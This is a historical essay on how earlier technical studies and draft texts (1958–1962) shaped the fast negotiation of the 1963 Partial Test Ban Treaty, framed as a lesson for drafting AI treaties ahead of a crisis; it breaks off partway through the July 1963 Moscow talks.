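# Prepared texts and technical groundwork behind arms control agreements reached soon after a crisis

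## What preparation could contribute to a fast agreement

In an arms control agreement, states promise to limit certain weapons, give them up, or handle them in ways that make accidental war less likely. Such agreements usually take years, but a few followed a crisis within weeks or months. The best known is the partial test ban of 1963, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought Washington and Moscow close to nuclear war. Nine months after the crisis, negotiators from the three countries met in Moscow and settled the treaty in about ten days.

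The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1963 test ban treaty in ten days. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis is not the only possible explanation for this speed, because the three governments had been negotiating about a test ban since 1958. By the summer of 1963 they had years of expert study, several drafts and a long list of known disagreements to work from. The treaty took ten days, nine months or five years, depending on whether one counts from the start of the final talks, the crisis or the first negotiations, and the explanation for its timing depends on the same choice. The existing drafts can explain why the final talks were short, but not why they opened in July 1963 rather than in November 1962, when the same drafts were available.

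Researchers and campaigners are now drafting treaties on artificial intelligence. Their work is more likely to speed up an agreement after a future shock if preparation accounted for much of the speed in cases like this one.

### From study to entry into force

Governments make an arms control agreement in roughly six steps, though they often go back and repeat one. First, experts study what a ban would cover and whether violations could be detected. For a test ban, they had to find out whether instruments could distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. A government then turns its aims into a draft, with articles that define the banned activity, specify verification (how each party checks that the others comply) and set the terms for withdrawal.

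Negotiating the text is usually the longest part of reaching an arms control agreement. Delegations put square brackets around wording they have not agreed on and revise this "rolling text" over many sessions. Delegates can rarely remove an important bracket without instructions from their governments. Ministries, military staffs and allies argue over what those instructions should say, so a dispute about a single number can delay a conference for months.

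Signature fixes the text and declares an intention to be bound. Ratification is the formal consent that binds the state, and it usually requires a vote at home; in the United States, two thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. The treaty enters into force once enough states, or particular states that it names, have ratified it. The three powers completed these steps quickly in 1963, signing their treaty on 5 August and bringing it into force on 10 October. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also forbids underground tests, in 1996, but thirty years later it is still not in force.

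Preparation mostly shortens study, drafting and negotiation. Drafting a treaty early does not win it sixty-seven votes in the Senate, although senators who have held hearings on the subject for years may need less persuading.

### Four degrees of groundwork

Groundwork is everything people prepare before a crisis that an agreement later uses, including studies, drafts, negotiated clauses, tested equipment and trained people. It comes in four degrees, which differ mainly in how many of the people whose approval matters have already given it.

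A *technical study* establishes what instruments can detect, at what distance, and how often they would raise a false alarm. When nobody yet knows whether a ban could be verified, such a study may save more time than anything else, because experiments and field trials take time however urgently leaders want an agreement. It does little to shorten the bargaining, since two governments can accept the same detection figures and still disagree about how much undetected cheating they can tolerate.

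An *outside draft* is a treaty text that researchers or campaigners write without a government's mandate. It gives officials a starting text and a checklist of what to define, whom to put in charge of inspections and what to do when a party leaves. This may save a practised legal department only a few weeks' work. No ministry has cleared the text, and other states have no reason to treat it as an offer. Its larger effect may be to get officials used to an idea before they need it.

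A *one-sided draft* is a text that one government or alliance has written and the other side has not accepted. It saves time because the defence ministry, the diplomats and perhaps the allies on the side that wrote it have already agreed on what to ask for, and disputes among them can last as long as the talks abroad. Their delegation can present the text on the first morning, but the other delegation still has to read it, decide how far to trust it and answer it.

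A *negotiated text* is wording that the future parties have already bargained over, even if disputed parts remain in brackets. It can save years because leaders only have to settle the bracketed parts, and a crisis may make them willing to do so. Even a text that is nine-tenths agreed may be hard to finish, however, since the remaining brackets are the ones that several rounds of talks failed to remove. Agreed wording can also become outdated. A limit that suited both sides may suit neither after one of them has built a new weapon.

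### Crises and policy windows

The usual argument for having a text ready comes from the study of domestic politics. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why the US federal government takes up some proposals and neglects others for decades. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, describe his answer as three separate streams. In the problem stream, attention shifts abruptly from one problem to the next. In the policy stream, officials, academics and interest groups slowly develop solutions, often with some other problem in mind. The politics stream includes anything that makes policymakers willing to act, such as a change of government or a swing in the national mood. Major change requires all three streams to come together, which happens only for a short period called a policy window.

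Preparation matters in this account because a workable proposal takes far longer to develop than attention lasts, so one started after the shock will usually be ready too late. Advocates therefore "lie in wait", in Kingdon's phrase, with their solutions at hand. While they wait, they circulate papers, testify at hearings and trim their proposals until specialists think them feasible and politicians think them affordable, a process Kingdon called softening.

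If he is right, the number of days a ready text saves is a poor measure of its value. If a window stays open for six months, governments can adopt a text that needs four more months of work, but they will probably never adopt one that needs eight. Readiness may even help to open the window, since Cairney and Zahariadis conclude from Kingdon's work that policymakers may pay sustained attention to a problem only when they know that a solution exists.

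The economist Milton Friedman wrote in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that when it comes "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". This claim is more about the direction of change than its speed. The crisis forces governments to act, and the available ideas determine what they do. After a confrontation like the one over Cuba, those ideas include plans for more missiles as well as treaties. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, cite the political climate after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which George W. Bush and Dick Cheney used to argue for what became the invasion of Iraq.

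The ready solution does not have to fit the problem either. Kingdon drew on an older model of organisations in which people with a favourite solution look for a problem to attach it to. The test ban looks a little like that, because the Cuban crisis was caused by Soviet missiles on the island, which a ban on atmospheric tests would not have removed.

There are reasons to be cautious about applying these ideas to treaties. Kingdon studied one national government, whereas a treaty requires a policy window to be open at the same time in every country whose signature is needed. Cairney and Zahariadis mention foreign policy as a possible exception to the rule that presidents can raise an issue but struggle to produce a solution. A president who can have a negotiating position drafted may depend less on advocates who already have one prepared.

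Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, describes a slower kind of groundwork that need not involve a treaty text. He studies the American specialists who worked out the theory of nuclear arms control. He calls them an epistemic community, a network of experts with shared knowledge and shared beliefs about what causes what. Nobody had lived through a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders took their expectations of such a war, and of how to control it, from these specialists' theories and models. Adler traces the ideas into American policy, then to the Soviet Union, and finally into the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited both powers' missile defences.

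Governments cannot acquire that kind of common understanding in the two weeks after a crisis. But shared ideas may well make an agreement possible without making it quick. In Adler's own case, the talks that led to the 1972 treaty opened in November 1969 and lasted two and a half years.

### Other reasons for speed

The simplest alternative to preparation as an explanation is that the crisis changed what leaders wanted. President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had come close to nuclear war, and two leaders who both want a treaty can have their officials write one in a month. On this view, existing drafts are only a convenience. A change in what leaders wanted would also help explain the nine-month delay, which the existence of a text does not. Kennedy had much the same files in the autumn of 1962, but only on 10 June 1963 did he announce new talks and promise that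 the United States would hold no more atmospheric tests as long as other states held none. If changed wishes are enough, though, some agreements should have come just as fast without a prepared text.

The partial test ban may also have dealt with an easy subject. The treaty is short and required nobody to dismantle anything. A test in the open air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can detect from outside, so the parties could do without on-site inspection (visits by foreign inspectors to check a suspicious event). Perhaps the agreements that governments reach within weeks of a crisis are those that would take weeks at any time, but this does not easily explain why nobody signed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1960, when one would not have been much harder to check.

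The test ban that negotiators finished in ten days covered only the part on which the parties were no longer far apart. In his June speech, Kennedy had looked forward to a comprehensive ban. Some six weeks later, the negotiators settled for a partial one because the two sides could not agree on how to detect underground tests and how many inspections that would take. Underground testing went on for decades.

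These explanations can all be partly true, and the last does not really compete with the others, because negotiators can quickly drop the hard part of a treaty only if earlier work has shown them where it begins. In this case, the US–British draft of 27 August 1962, which the delegations worked through in Moscow, had already left that part out.

### The trouble with studying only successes

Any treaty that governments signed soon after a crisis probably had some earlier draft, written a few years before. This is weaker evidence that drafts matter than it seems, because officials and academics write drafts about a great many things. In a hypothetical set of a hundred crises, eighty have a draft at hand, and eight of those eighty end in an agreement. Of the twenty without a draft, two end in an agreement. Someone who studies only the ten agreements will find a draft behind eight of them and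 conclude that drafts matter, even though one crisis in ten ends in an agreement whether or not there is a draft.

Historians trace the origins of treaties that exist, but few people write about drafts that were never used. The list of crises is selective in the same way. Petridou and colleagues point out that no one can know in advance whether an event will substantially affect the political agenda, so the events people remember as turning points tend to be those followed by change. They also found few systematic attempts to study what advocates of a policy do during crises, and when. The idea of a policy window can also hide this selection problem. If a window counts as open only when a proposal succeeds, no case could count against the theory. Cairney and Zahariadis raise the related concern that the metaphor may be too flexible for anyone to identify what each of its elements causes.

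The results are modest in accounts that also count failures. Most of Kingdon's policy windows close before anyone uses them. Friedman listed fourteen government activities he considered unjustified. Twenty years later he reported that only one, peacetime conscription, had ended, and he was not confident it would stay ended. On many of the others, policy had moved further from his position. He credited the change in public opinion to experience of inflation, the Vietnam War, and the disappointments of Russia and China, rather than to books like his own.

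A fair test of preparation must include crises after which governments had a prepared text but reached no agreement. If there are many of these, a text achieves little without leaders who want to use it. The test must also include fast agreements reached without a prepared text, since even one or two would show that speed is possible without one. The successes are still worth examining if one asks whether the negotiators had the earlier text at hand, how much of its wording survived, and which disputes they could skip because someone had already settled or dropped them. With so few crises to compare, these details are better evidence than any success rate.

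## The test ban before the crisis: expert talks and drafts, 1958 to 1962

The United States and the Soviet Union began preparing for a test ban before they agreed on the purpose of the preparation. Radioactive fallout had alarmed the public since 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the men aboard. At first the Soviet government wanted testing to stop before a monitoring system was built, while the American government wanted the monitoring first. At disarmament talks in London in 1957, the Soviet delegation unexpectedly agreed to set up control posts before a treaty was signed, and accepted a British suggestion that technical groups study how to monitor one. But it wanted a test ban for its own sake, while the Western governments wanted one only as a first step towards wider disarmament. On 31 March 1958, nine days after finishing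 a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced a halt on condition that the United States and Britain stopped too. President Dwight Eisenhower considered this a publicity move and proposed instead that scientists from both sides study how to detect violations. Khrushchev objected that a ban was a political question, not a scientific one, but he agreed in May. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the Soviet side regarded the talks as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans meant them to settle whether a treaty was feasible.

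### The Conference of Experts

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada sat as a single Western team under the American James Fisk. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent separate delegations. Yevgeni Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. The US State Department sent three junior observers, and the American scientists had no instructions on how small an explosion the monitoring system should be able to detect.

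They assessed each detection method. Pressure waves in the air would reveal a one-kiloton explosion (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) up to an altitude of 30 or perhaps 50 kilometres. In the oceans, sound from even a small explosion carries 10,000 kilometres. An explosion on or above the ground also sends out a radio pulse, but beyond about 1,000 kilometres it is hard to distinguish from lightning. Radioactive debris is the only conclusive evidence. Ground posts could collect it five to twenty days after a test, and aircraft within two to five days. For explosions at very high altitudes, the scientists had only theory to rely on, and they recommended no particular technique.

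The aircraft were disputed for several weeks because the Soviet delegation feared espionage. It eventually agreed that a country's own planes could collect samples over its territory, on routes set in advance and with foreign observers aboard. Herbert Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a Western account that the CIA released in 1993, calls this the first major political concession of the conference.

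Underground explosions were the hardest to identify, so they determined how many control posts the network needed. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 posts, spaced to detect pressure waves in the air. The American physicists Harold Brown and Richard Latter calculated that identifying 90 per cent of one-kiloton underground explosions would take about 650. Sir William Penney, for the British, then suggested about 170, which would recognise some 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion but only a small percentage of those equivalent to one kiloton. The conference recommended a similar network of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about thirty specialists, and some ten ships. Scoville expected 15 to 20 of the posts to be on Soviet territory.

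The choice of five kilotons over one was a judgement about acceptable risk, and no American with political authority had made it. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes how Fisk tried to find out from Washington whether Penney's system would leave the United States with an acceptable risk, and got no assurance. The scientists agreed to the system anyway, and diplomats treated the figure of 170 to 180 posts as fixed for the next three years.

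Scoville left the conference believing that the Soviet government did not plan to test in secret, because its scientists had pressed for a network that could detect explosions as small as one kiloton. Late in the conference, they had also accepted that inspectors might have to visit the site of a suspicious event. But the experts did not settle who could send the inspectors. The Western side wanted every unidentified event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet side wanted an international commission to decide each case, with a veto for its members.

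### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

A test buried deeply enough releases no debris, so the only evidence outside the site is seismic waves. The fastest of these, the P-wave, travels through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. If enough stations record its arrival time, seismologists can work out where it started. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* put the existing American network's chance of detecting an underground explosion of ten kilotons or more at 90 to 100 per cent, but the network could not identify one as nuclear.

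To distinguish explosions from earthquakes, the experts relied on the direction of the ground's first movement. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground first moves down at some stations. A clear downward first movement therefore shows that an event was an earthquake. Upward first movements at every station don't prove that it was an explosion, because there may have been no station in the right place, or close enough, to record a downward one.

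The experts wanted five stations to record a clear first motion from each event. When an event is small, the ground's background trembling can hide the first movement, and someone reading the trace may mistake the next swing for it. A network for one-kiloton tests therefore needed many more stations than one for five-kiloton tests. The method also gave the West a reason not to rely on stations staffed only by the country under suspicion, because a technician could switch a few wires in a seismograph to make an upward movement look like a downward one, and so make an explosion look like an earthquake.

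Small tests are also harder to pick out because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. The experts estimated that each year 20 to 100 earthquakes on the continents would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1958, calculated that this meant two to eight suspicious events a month, each requiring a search of 40 to 80 square miles. Inspectors would look for recently used mine shafts, fresh excavations and signs of supplies moving in. To prove a violation, they might have to drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample.

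### The Hardtack data and the big hole

The experts' seismic estimates depended on a single underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of September 1957. In the autumn of 1958 the United States fired eight more in Nevada as part of a series called Hardtack II. Two of them, of 5 and 19 kilotons, gave good enough records to check the estimates. American seismologists concluded that they had overestimated Rainier's seismic magnitude, which was about 4.06 instead of 4.25. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, this correction meant that an explosion of any given size could be confused with several times as many earthquakes as they had thought. The first motion was also fainter than they had expected, so it would have to exceed the background noise by three to one instead of two to one.

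In January 1959 the American delegate, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin that the network agreed the previous summer would be as reliable as promised only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, not five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year worldwide could be mistaken for five-kiloton explosions, while the experts had estimated 20 to 100.

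Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, cast further doubt on the control system. He calculated that a bomb set off inside a large enough underground cavity would not permanently deform the surrounding rock, and that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Specialists call the technique decoupling. Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a test ban, had presented a paper at the Conference of Experts purporting to prove that it could not work. Late in 1959 he and Latter explained to Soviet scientists how decoupling could work. Bethe later recalled that the Russians seemed stunned, since the theory implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a huge scale. The State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group* records the Western scientists' conclusion that the "large hole" required re-examining the whole control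 system.

A panel of American scientists under Lloyd Berkner also looked for ways to improve detection. It estimated that setting off an explosion in a cavity would probably weaken the seismic signal by about a factor of ten. The panel wanted each control post to have about 100 seismometers instead of ten, which, according to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, would make signals 1.5 to 2.5 times clearer against the noise. It also proposed unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions, which it estimated could identify 98 per cent of events the size of a one-kiloton explosion. It asked for about $18 million a year for better instruments and data, when national support for American seismology was about $0.7 million a year. The government funded the research as Project Vela.

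The Soviet delegates at first refused to discuss the Hardtack data because the instruments were not those the experts had specified. When a technical working group took up the data in late 1959, the Soviet scientists had better objections. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded the two main explosions had calibrated their instruments well enough to measure magnitude. The Americans had also averaged in readings from the "shadow zone", between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, where a layer deep in the Earth bends the waves away and weakens the signal. Including these readings lowered the calculated magnitudes of the two explosions. The working group broke up on 18 December with three sets of conclusions, and Fedorov attacked the Americans' scientific integrity.

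Later measurements favored the optimists. Romney had expected 100 to 500 of the confusing five-kiloton events each year in the Soviet Union and China. According to Richards and Zavales, seismologists understood by the early 1970s that the true number was about zero. Cavities also proved hard to make. The Americans planned one for a test of only a tenth of a kiloton and estimated that it would cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it.

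The early studies helped the negotiations by giving the diplomats a common vocabulary and a monitoring network to argue about, but they also did harm by supplying precise figures based on one explosion. When data from three later explosions contradicted those figures, the Soviet side suspected that the Americans were trying to back out. The Americans needed about four years and a large research programme to get adequate data for a negotiating position.

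### How many inspections

On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only the tests it thought could be monitored. The treaty would forbid tests in the atmosphere, under water and, as far as the parties could agree on controls, in outer space. Underground it would forbid tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, a threshold that could be lowered as research improved the instruments. American scientists of the time related magnitude *m* to yield *Y*, in kilotons, by the formula *m* = 3.9 + ⅔ log *Y*, so magnitude 4.75 corresponded to about 19 kilotons.

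The proposal included a quota of inspections, set by one of two rules. Inspectors would visit either 20 per cent of all events the network located above the threshold or, if the two sides could agree on how to recognise an earthquake, 30 per cent of those left unidentified. The Americans believed that about 100 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 occurred in the Soviet Union each year, so the first rule would give about 20 inspections. The usual estimate of unidentified events was 60 to 100, so the second would give 18 to 30. The American delegate therefore spoke of about twenty inspections a year.

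In 1962 Project Vela produced a better earthquake count. The old count, extrapolated from records of 1932 and 1936, was much too high. The table applies the 20 per cent rule to both counts, as Jacobson and Stein give them, and shows how much the results depended on the threshold and the quality of the data.

| Threshold | Explosion thought equivalent (in tuff, a volcanic rock) | Soviet earthquakes a year, old count | Inspections at 20% | Soviet earthquakes a year, 1962 count | Inspections at 20% |
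|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 4.75 | 19 kilotons | 100 | 20 | 40 | 8 |
| Magnitude 4.0 | 2 kilotons | 600 | 120 | 170 | 34 |

In 1961 the Soviet government offered three inspections a year, while the United States asked for 20 and later for 12 to 20. With better data, American scientists estimated that only 10 to 15 events a year above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union would remain unidentified. The West had unknowingly been demanding enough inspections to visit nearly all of these events, and possibly more inspections than there were events.

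By the time the new count arrived, however, the West had dropped the threshold because it now wanted to ban underground tests of every size. Smaller events therefore counted too, and in August 1962 the American ambassador, Arthur Dean, put the number of unidentified events at 50 to 75 a year. Three inspections would have covered 4 to 6 per cent of them, and ten would have covered 13 to 20 per cent. The Soviet negotiators had maintained since 1959 that the number of inspections was a political matter, and they were largely right. Seismologists cannot determine how many are enough, because that depends on how large a chance of exposure would deter a government from cheating and on how much that government fears what foreign inspectors might see.

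The magnitude 4.75 threshold that the United States proposed in 1960 would have restricted Soviet testing much more tightly than American testing, though nobody could have measured the disparity at the time. The hard rock at the main Soviet test site transmits seismic waves more strongly than the rock in Nevada. Richards and Zavales calculate from later data that magnitude 4.75 corresponded to about ten kilotons in Nevada but only about 2.5 kilotons at the Soviet site.

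### The articles negotiated in Geneva

Diplomats started work on the text well before the scientists fell out. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened a conference in Geneva on 31 October 1958 and soon stopped testing. They argued about the agenda for three weeks, then went ahead without one. The Soviet delegation proposed a draft of five short articles that relied on the experts' network but set up no organisation to run it. Western delegates rejected the draft, and the Soviets then agreed to include a control commission.

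The delegates adopted four articles in their first 28 meetings. After Wadsworth presented the new seismic data, they adopted none for more than forty meetings, then adopted three on 19 March 1959, just before the Easter recess. One of the three kept the treaty in force indefinitely but let a party withdraw if others did not fulfil its terms. Another required a review of the control system after two years. By the end of 1959 the three governments had agreed on a preamble, seventeen articles and an annex, more than any arms control talks had achieved since the Second World War.

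Both sides had made concessions to reach this text. The Western governments had dropped their demand that a test ban depend on progress in other kinds of disarmament. The Soviet government had accepted a control organisation and agreed to allow four or five foreigners at each control post rather than two. But the two sides were further apart than the number of agreed articles suggests. They still disagreed about whether the organisation could act against the wishes of a nuclear power, and this dispute affected most of the others.

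Eisenhower had already proposed a smaller ban in a letter to Khrushchev on 13 April 1959. As a first step, it would have ended tests in the atmosphere up to an altitude of 50 kilometres, with a few international controls. Khrushchev refused because the United States would go on testing underground and in space.

The threshold proposal of 1960 made more progress. On 19 March the Soviet government accepted the limit of seismic magnitude 4.75 and a joint research programme, provided that all parties also suspended tests below that limit. It offered no inspection quota. In May the Americans still wanted 21 control posts on Soviet territory, while the Soviet delegation would allow 15. The two sides had not agreed on control posts or inspections when John F. Kennedy won the presidential election in November.

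Kennedy's negotiators and the British set out their whole position in a draft treaty on 18 April 1961. The draft kept the threshold and the elaborate 1958 network. Some of its provisions had come out of the bargaining in Geneva, including those that gave each side a part in inspecting the other. The Soviet government rejected it. On 28 August Dean offered to drop the threshold in return for more posts or inspections. Three days later the Soviet Union ended its moratorium. It then held a series of tests that it had clearly been preparing for some time.

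Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, responded on 3 September by offering to ban atmospheric tests without any international controls, but the Soviet Union kept testing. On 28 November the Soviet government produced a short draft that would have immediately banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and suspended underground tests until the parties agreed on a control system. The Western governments had just seen one unpoliced moratorium collapse and would not accept another. The Geneva conference closed on 29 January 1962.

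### Eighteen nations and a new position in Washington

The talks resumed on 14 March 1962 in a larger forum, the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee. Its members were five NATO countries, five Warsaw Pact countries and eight non-aligned countries, although France never took its seat. Robert Martin, an American delegate, recalled in an oral history interview with the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST) that the non-aligned delegations expected six to eight weeks of discussion to produce an agreement for the ministers to come back and sign.

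The three nuclear powers met separately in a subcommittee to discuss a US–British draft and the Soviet draft of November 1961, holding 18 meetings by 1 June. On 16 April the eight non-aligned countries submitted a memorandum suggesting a compromise in which existing national observation stations would do much of the monitoring. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Communication Dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen of the Conference* (1962) records that the Soviet government would consider the suggestions as "a basis" for negotiation, while the United States and Britain accepted them as "one of the bases".

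The first substantial results from Project Vela reached Washington that spring. Besides the lower earthquake count, researchers had found that a seismograph at the bottom of a deep hole could be five to ten times as sensitive as one on the surface. An American network had also picked up a French underground test in the Sahara. However, a test in loose alluvium gave a signal only one seventh as strong as the same test in tuff, making it harder to detect. On balance, underground tests now looked easier to detect from a distance, and the administration began to rewrite its position.

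Officials considered four courses: standing by the 1961 draft, proposing a partial ban, proposing a simpler comprehensive ban, or sending a technical assessment to Geneva with no new draft. They prepared texts for both kinds of ban and sent them to the departments for comment. The Committee of Principals, made up of the heads of the agencies concerned, discussed new versions with Kennedy at four meetings between 26 July and 1 August. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff attended all four, and officials consulted leading members of Congress. The American government had thus finished clearing the texts internally almost a year before the Moscow talks.

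James Goodby, who worked on the test ban in Washington, told ADST that he wrote most of the partial treaty himself that summer, with help from Thomas Pickering. They took it through five drafts with the British before showing it to the Defense Department. Goodby also remembers devising the plan for two treaties, but Senator Albert Gore had proposed a partial ban in 1958, and several officials in the Kennedy administration had argued for one before Goodby's draft existed.

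The principals approved the partial ban only as a fallback, but two developments in Geneva brought it forward. The Soviet delegates dismissed the comprehensive proposal as soon as Dean outlined it, because it still required inspections. On 25 July the Brazilian delegate pointed out that the nuclear powers disagreed mainly about underground tests, and suggested concentrating on tests in the atmosphere and outer space. By early August all eight non-aligned countries supported some form of partial ban.

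### The two drafts of 27 August 1962

On 27 August the United States and Britain tabled both treaties and invited the Soviet government to accept either. The comprehensive draft was shorter than the 1961 draft but still complicated. It provided for a commission of fifteen states: four from the West, four from the East and seven non-aligned. Countries would run the monitoring stations on their own soil, under international observers. The draft left the annual number of inspections blank, but the British delegate, Joseph Godber, said it would be "a double handful at most".

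The draft of a partial ban had a preamble and six articles, and did not provide for an organisation or inspectors. Each party would promise not to test in the atmosphere, above it or at sea. It would also promise not to test anywhere else if the explosion spread radioactive debris beyond its own territory. This second promise was partly meant to stop a government from covering a bomb with a shovelful of earth and calling the test underground. The basic undertaking used the same wording as the comprehensive draft, which had taken it from the first article of the 1961 text. A party could withdraw after asking for a conference of all the parties and giving at least sixty days' notice.

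The technical work had shown that this ban could do without inspectors, though not that every violation would be detected. William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told senators in July that the United States could detect atmospheric tests, except small ones, from outside the Soviet Union. Underwater tests were also reasonably easy to detect, he said. Tests in outer space were difficult to detect, but monitoring posts on Soviet soil would improve the chances only modestly. Inspectors would therefore have added little in these three environments, but they might be the only way to prove that an underground test had taken place.

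Even so, atmospheric tests below one kiloton in the Soviet Union would escape notice without stations in the country. The Defense Department's Paul Nitze called the American ability to detect explosions in outer space "very limited and unevaluated", and the first satellites designed for the purpose were a year from launch. Nobody outside the Soviet Union could have proved that it had tested in one of its lakes. The drafters banned such tests anyway, partly because the United States did not want to test in Lake Michigan. They could accept these gaps because the tests most useful to a cheater would take place underground, where the partial draft permitted testing. A comprehensive ban would have covered underground tests too, and Nitze told senators that even with the proposed network a government could carry out tests of two or three kilotons in alluvium with some confidence of escaping detection.

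The Soviet delegation rejected both drafts at once. It said that the comprehensive treaty repeated the old Western position and that its inspections would be used to collect military information. It opposed the partial treaty because the United States could go on testing underground. Foster's agency had predicted in July that the Soviets would raise this objection and then demand an unpoliced moratorium on underground tests. Dean and Godber ruled out such a moratorium. The committee went into recess on 7 September, five weeks before the Cuban crisis began.

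Scientists from East and West had agreed on the 1958 report, but by then its seismic figures were no longer considered reliable. The seventeen articles had been negotiated for a comprehensive treaty, and much of their text would be of no use in a ban without a control organisation. The Americans and British alone had written the draft that would later be used, and the Soviet government had just rejected it.

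Jacobson and Stein observe that with a moratorium on underground tests, the Western partial draft would have been almost equivalent to the Soviet government's own draft of November 1961. Four years of talks had reduced the dispute over a partial ban largely to the question of what to do about underground tests in the meantime. Khrushchev dropped the demand for a moratorium on 2 July 1963. The State Department's *Editorial Note* recounts that in Moscow on 15 July he refused all inspections, and the negotiators then turned to the partial ban.

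## How the Moscow negotiators used the 1962 draft in July 1963

When the Cuban crisis ended on 28 October 1962, the three governments went back to the comprehensive ban rather than the partial one. In early November, according to the State Department, the United States and Britain asked the UN General Assembly to urge a treaty that would prohibit tests "in all environments for all time". On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory. He thought this would satisfy the Americans because the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, had understood Dean to say on 30 October that two to four would be enough. Kennedy answered that Dean had mentioned eight to ten. In February 1963 the Americans came down to seven, but the Soviet government would not go above three.

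The negotiators had both drafts of 27 August 1962 at hand all winter. According to a United Nations report, the test-ban subcommittee in Geneva met six times between 26 November and 20 December, and the full committee met 25 times between 12 February and 10 April. The Press, in *Test-Ban Target* (1962), reported that Kuznetsov wanted all tests to end by 1 January 1963 and that the Americans were about to propose the same date, provided that a workable treaty was in place. No such treaty was in place by then.

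Interest in a more limited treaty grew in the spring. On 27 May, 34 American senators proposed that the United States seek a ban on tests in the atmosphere and under water. But the talks that Kennedy announced on 10 June were still supposed to produce a comprehensive ban. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 2*, officials preparing for the talks listed four possible subjects on 13 June: a comprehensive ban, a partial ban, a non-aggression pact and an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. They spent the most time on the last, which the Defense Department preferred. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, brought up the partial ban, but others doubted that it would do much to keep more countries from getting the bomb. W. Averell Harriman, the under secretary of state whom Kennedy had chosen to lead the delegation, was not optimistic either.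 He said that if the Americans expected a refusal, they should either stay at home or treat the trip as propaganda.

In a speech in East Berlin on 2 July, Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Americans had had their text for ten months, but according to the same memorandum, the partial ban got much more serious attention in Washington only after this offer. Khrushchev had also linked his offer, ambiguously, to a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Harriman (1963), in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, reported from London on 12 July that Macmillan wanted to conclude the test ban by itself if possible.

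### The first two days on the text

Khrushchev received Harriman and Lord Hailsham, the British science minister, on 15 July, and the two sides exchanged drafts. The Soviet test ban draft named France as an original party until Khrushchev agreed to remove it. The Western negotiators worked from the 1962 text. Adrian Fisher, a senior official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, did much of the drafting. In *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*, he and Harriman described the state of the talks "with reference to preamble and six articles of August 27 draft".

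Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, took over the talks from Khrushchev on 16 July. He and Harriman went through the two test ban drafts article by article at Harriman's suggestion, leaving the preamble for later. Harriman's long account of that afternoon, *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, reports that Gromyko accepted the clause forbidding any explosion, including underground ones, that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. He also accepted the promise not to help other states test, the requirement that every original party agree to an amendment, and entry into force after ratification. He refused outright Article II, which made an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, and Article III, on withdrawal. He said the wording would be easy once they agreed on substance.

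A drafting committee under Fisher and Tsarapkin met at 11 a.m. to work on Article I. The State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17* reports that by three that afternoon the committee had a complete text with one disagreement, over the bracketed phrase "except as provided in Article II", which would have left room for peaceful explosions. Diplomats in Geneva had spent years on what to ban and how to check it, but with underground tests set aside, the Moscow committee worked out the scope of the ban in one meeting.

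### Changes to the scope clause

On 19 July the Soviet delegation reopened the article by handing over its own complete treaty text, compiled from both sides' positions, with an addition to the debris clause. Gromyko worried that explosions half underground and half in the atmosphere might escape a later ban on underground tests, so he wanted the treaty to provide for them. Harriman objected to a treaty that regulated another treaty "not yet in existence". According to the State Department's *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*, he also complained that Washington had studied these articles for months, that each phrase had a definite meaning, and that he now faced new language. Hailsham said he could sign either version.

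Harriman's complaint shows a drawback of a well-prepared text. Because the American departments had cleared particular words in 1962, he could not accept even a harmless addition without asking them again. Two days later, during a short recess, the Americans and British wrote a sentence saying that the clause did not prejudice a later treaty banning all tests, and the Soviet side accepted it with minor changes.

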